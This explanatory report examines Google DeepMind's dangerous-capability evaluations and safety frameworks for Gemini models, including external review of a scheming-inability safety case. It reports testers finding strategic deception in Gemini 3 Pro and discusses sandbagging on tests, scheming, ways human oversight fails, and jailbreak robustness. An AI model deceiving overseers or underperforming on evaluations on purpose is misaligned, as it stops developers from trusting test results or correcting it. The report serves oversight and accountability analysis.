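In the CBRN row, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below an alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark and about the same on one for troubleshooting virology experiments. Google had rewritten the CCL between the two assessments. Under version 2.0, a model reached the CCL if it could significantly help someone with few resources follow scientific protocols, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Under version 3.0, the help must result in additional expected harm on a severe scale.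 A model with just as much biological knowledge can fall short of the new definition if experts think few people could use its answers to carry out an attack.

Google also had better evidence by then. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Such a trial can test whether a model's answers help people do physical work, which a multiple-choice test cannot. The results were preliminary and did not cover Gemini 3 Pro, so they were only indirect evidence about that model. Because Google had changed both the definition and the evidence it used, the new verdict doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than Deep Think.

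Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges in Google's older cybersecurity test, which brought the test close to its limit. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. In two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved the challenges properly. Google had expected models to outgrow these tests and had commissioned 13 harder challenges, but Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The harder challenges simulate whole attacks, from scouting a network to breaking further into it.

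That result is the main reason to believe Google's finding that the model was below the cyber CCL. It is stronger evidence than failures on isolated tasks would be, because a serious attack requires many steps to work together. But Google called the results preliminary, and a score of zero doesn't show whether the model failed at the first step or the last. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published policies, the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

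External testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could occasionally affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. This reasoning would not hold for a later model that was equally inclined to deceive but better at hiding it.

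### Gemini 4 Argon and the case for safeguards

Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, as *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

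Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, including risks from machine learning research. It assesses Argon against the new TCLs as well as the CCLs. Google found that some parts of AI development are becoming automated, with humans still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the process from end to end. This suggests that Argon falls short of the research automation CCL, which would require it to replace a whole team. The CBRN assessment also considers whether Argon recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose.

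Google also ran separate tests of its safeguards against misuse. Coverage evaluations test whether the safeguards catch the full range of dangerous requests they are meant to catch. Adversarial robustness tests measure how well they resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. Google ran both kinds of test for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological threats.

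These tests support a different claim from the one Google made about Gemini 3 Pro, which was mainly that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that arguments based on capability tests are enough for models that lack the abilities required for certain severe risks. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* shows how a developer could make such an argument about cyberattacks, by dividing the main claim into narrower ones and supporting each with evidence. Once a model may have these abilities, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent people from using them. Google did this for Deep Think before returning to an argument about ability for Gemini 3 Pro.

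It is harder to prove that safeguards are adequate than to show that a model has a dangerous ability, because many failed jailbreak attempts do not rule out one that works. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%. At that rate, a million attempts could still produce 10,000 successes. Real attackers would also learn from their failures and share whatever worked. Google therefore needs evidence that its monitoring would catch an attacker who got past the model's refusals, and that its security would stop anyone from stealing the weights and removing the refusals.

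Evidence that safeguards work also goes out of date faster than evidence about a model's abilities. Those abilities stay much the same after release unless someone finds a better way to bring them out, but people can invent new jailbreaks at any time. The framework allows for this by letting Google revise a safety case in response to incidents and other information gathered after release.

Google gave the Fairwind users access to Argon without the usual guardrails, so tests of how often the model refuses dangerous requests are little help in judging the risk from this group. The safety argument for them depends on how carefully Google chose them and whether it would notice if one of them, or someone who had stolen an account, used the model for an attack.

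## What outside reviewers found

Google decides for itself whether a model such as Argon is safe enough to release. Outsiders can check that judgement by reading the documents the company publishes or by testing its models. Readers can find gaps in the company's argument that a model is safe, but they have to trust the test results behind it. Testers can check those results if they have enough access to the model and are free to publish what they find.

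### The tests and the reasoning built on them

Readers who discussed the 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues online worked from the published text. They welcomed its detail but noted that the tests came after Gemini 1.0's release and so could not have informed that release. One reader thought the tests for spotting software vulnerabilities were too flawed to include, and doubted that the persuasion tests revealed much about political persuasion. Another was also sceptical of drawing conclusions from the persuasion tests, but considered them well worth reporting. Reporting such tests is reasonable in a pilot study, as long as nobody treats the scores as proof that a model is safe.

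In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that used test scores to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that involves searching an argument for any credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Phuong clarified the main claim for them and the company had a chance to comment on a draft, but they had no other contact with Google DeepMind.

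The safety case has two premises. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers looked for weaknesses in each premise and in how the claim was defined.

The reviewers found that the claim was poorly defined. Google DeepMind did not specify how much damage counts as "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the software, tools and long-term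 memory that people might attach to it. It was also unclear whether Google had used the document to decide on a release or had written it purely as research.

Google DeepMind's first premise was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and it argued that a model under similar oversight would therefore need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this premise and offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

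The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage, but because they were accidents, they do not show that a saboteur could have got the same change approved on purpose. A model with access to the right system might need to deceive people only once, which is easier than hiding a long campaign.

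For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model lacked the abilities in real use. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective and many of the tests overlapped.

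Barrett and colleagues then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case. One concerns *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, which Google DeepMind had not ruled out. A low score for situational awareness suggests that a model could not sandbag, but it can't rule out sandbagging because a model that was sandbagging could also get a low score. It is somewhat reassuring that the AI Security Institute had no evidence of any model trying to sandbag spontaneously, although it found that models could sometimes do so when told to.

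Another counter-case is that human oversight can fail. AI systems can work faster than people can review their output, many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once, and reviewers get tired and start to trust the machine. The remaining counter-case is that testing the finished product is not enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also examine how an organisation builds and manages a dangerous system.

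These are demanding standards for what may have been a research exercise, and Barrett and colleagues say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They also praise the decision to publish the tests and the safety case's unusual explicitness about its structure and weaknesses. Google DeepMind had itself listed several possible objections and still expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers wanted to know how large the remaining risks were and why they were acceptable.

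Google DeepMind may rely less in future on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Rohin Shah, who heads its AGI Safety and Alignment team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that Google DeepMind would probably argue for Gemini's safety through *control*, at least for misalignment inside the company. Control means monitoring and restricting a model so that it cannot do serious damage even if it is misaligned. The reviewers' questions about oversight would then matter more, because the oversight would have to work against a capable model.

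### The framework

Three outside assessments of the Frontier Safety Framework relied mainly on published documents but addressed different questions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the policies of twelve companies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting deployment or development. Google DeepMind's policy, then at version 3.0, was one of six that had all nine. This check is useful for finding missing elements, but even a vague promise can count as present.

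*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement. The reviewer, who belongs to the research organisation GovAI but does not speak for it, likes the lower thresholds (TCLs), the stronger security level and the clearer account of the risk process. The reviewer is also glad that Google did not write a separate framework just to comply with regulations.

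The criticisms are mostly about missing detail. The two CBRN thresholds differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google does not define the boundary between them. Google also gives little indication of which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which the reviewer considers arguably the most important of the TCLs. Google says that it may involve outside parties "as needed", without saying when, in what role or with what information. The framework also doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

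The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies as a whole. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire, which Google DeepMind answered. Seven outside experts in AI and governance then graded the companies, each covering the subjects they knew best and choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each of six subjects, then averaged the six results. Google DeepMind came third with an overall C.

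| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score (A = 4.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Google DeepMind received the same grade as its two main rivals for risk assessment, the category most relevant to dangerous capability evaluations. The panel found that its model cards break down results in slightly less detail than theirs. It also criticised every company for not running human uplift trials on its current flagship model. The Panoplia trial, for example, did not cover Gemini 3 Pro.

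The overall score needs more caution because the Future of Life Institute could not verify companies' claims and admits that it is hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Companies also gain points on some indicators for agreeing or cooperating with campaigners. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could decline to endorse that statement and still test its models well. The panel's written criticisms are therefore more useful than the difference between scores of 2.01 and 2.28.

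Those criticisms closely match the Frontier Risk review on governance. The panel could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the company's executives, and it recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Google has named the council that decided on Deep Think, but naming it does not show that it could overrule the people who want to launch.

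### Whether companies should make firm promises

The index's most serious charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. One panel member wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

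METR did find conditions for halting both deployment and development in version 3.0, in December 2025. METR and the index can both be right, because the index also covers the period after the April 2026 release of version 3.1. The panel member might also have considered the older conditions too weak to count. Version 3.1 lets Google consider competitors' models when it judges the risk of a release, which fits the wider complaint that rivals' behaviour now affects safety standards.

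Shah had explained his doubts about firm commitments before the index appeared. He told Wiblin that research keeps changing, so a company that promises to take a particular action may later have to do something it knows to be a mistake. Two or three years earlier, he said, many people wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so that they could help with alignment research. Now many would rather remove it, because a model might learn from such writing to imitate a malicious AI, or learn about the safeguards that researchers plan to use against it. A company that had promised to include the writing would still have to do so.

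This is a good argument against promising to use a particular technique, but a weaker one against promises about results or procedures. A company can promise to publish its test results on the day of a release, or not to release a model above a certain level of risk, without knowing which safety methods will turn out best. A pause commitment is closer to these promises, although its threshold might need to change as tests improve.

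Shah would prefer the safety community to work on oversight by experts. His critics also want more outside review, so they disagree with him less than it seems. But expert oversight needs people with access to the evidence and some power to act on it, and Google has so far committed to very little on either. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier safety* page that it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company.

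### Publishing the results

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists several promises about publication that Google had made before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in late March 2025. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art, including their dangerous capability evaluations where it could responsibly disclose them. It joined a G7 code of conduct with a similar commitment that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in them.

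A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly.

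Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In it, the company said that a full technical report would follow once the 2.5 models were generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The introduction to the updated card of 9 May no longer mentioned the dangerous capabilities report. In August a group of British parliamentarians raised the issue in an open letter.

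Google's reply addresses the possible complaint that it released an untested model, but not the complaint about disclosure. The public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro in April, whatever Google called the release, and outsiders had no results to examine. Google later published a good deal, including the scores for cyberattacks and machine learning research. Still, that July, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed and Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) explains that other researchers can use such details to check a company's methods and improve their own.

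Shah also thinks that people overemphasize testing before every release. He told Wiblin that capabilities improve fairly smoothly, so a company that knows how much computing power and labour it is adding can roughly predict the next model's abilities. A model's tendency to misbehave can change much more between versions, because small changes in training can have large effects. He therefore supports checking before each launch whether a model will, for example, help write a suicide note, and says Google DeepMind will not launch if the results are bad enough.

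This is a reasonable case for testing capabilities at intervals, but smooth progress can still be fast. Gemini 3 Pro, released less than eight months after 2.5 Pro, solved nearly twice as many of Google's hard cyber challenges as the 2.5 models had. Testing at intervals works only if the alert thresholds leave enough room for a jump of that size. The argument also doesn't justify delaying the publication of results a company already has.

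### The missing card for Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (*Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, Google gave access only to selected cyber defenders so that it could collect their feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a wider release (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

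On 23 November, nearly two weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had no entry for Carbon. Its entry for Gemini 4 Argon was dated the day of that model's wide release. The newest entry was from 5 November, so Google may have been slow to update the page, and a card could have existed elsewhere. Google could also have run the tests without publishing a card.

Google would find it hard to argue that Carbon's cyber capabilities are too similar to Argon's to need a new assessment. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists cyber results that Google published for Carbon without guardrails, including 54.8% on a test called ExploitGym. It also reports that Carbon wrote secure code twice as often as Argon on an internal test. Benchmark scores like these help buyers compare models, but they don't replace a judgement about whether Carbon has reached the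 cyber CCL and what Google has done about it.

### Tests by people outside Google

The company Artificial Analysis tests Gemini models independently and publishes the results. It gave Carbon 59 points on its Intelligence Index, according to Franzen, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. The index measures general ability, so it can confirm that Carbon is a frontier model but can't show how much Carbon would help someone planning an attack.

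Google also arranges outside testing for dangerous capabilities, and it published its testers' unwelcome finding about strategic deception by Gemini 3 Pro. Google's report on Argon has sections on independent external testing for CBRN threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's panel notes that Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, offers to pay its outside testers. Payment gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which matters more if the company also controls what they can publish. However, skilled testers need an income, and being paid does not make their results wrong.

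In a comment about Gemini 3 on the newsletter thezvi, someone complained that Google had not named its outside testers. The commenter argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day and publish a fuller account later. That would be an easy improvement. An attacker would usually learn very little from a tester's name, while readers could use it to judge the tester's skill and independence.

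Government testers do not depend on Google for money. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Security Institute, and TrustList reports that the company took part with Carbon in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. The institute has published results from more than 30 frontier systems, but it combines them to show trends rather than to compare developers. It found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus when they used frontier models, compared with using the internet alone. This is therefore evidence about frontier AI in general and cannot settle whether a particular Gemini model has reached the CBRN threshold.

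The institute's work on safeguards is especially relevant to Argon, since Google now relies partly on safeguards to keep its models safe. The testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request. A comparable figure for each new Gemini model, from testers Google does not pay, would give outsiders a much better idea of how long its safeguards might hold.
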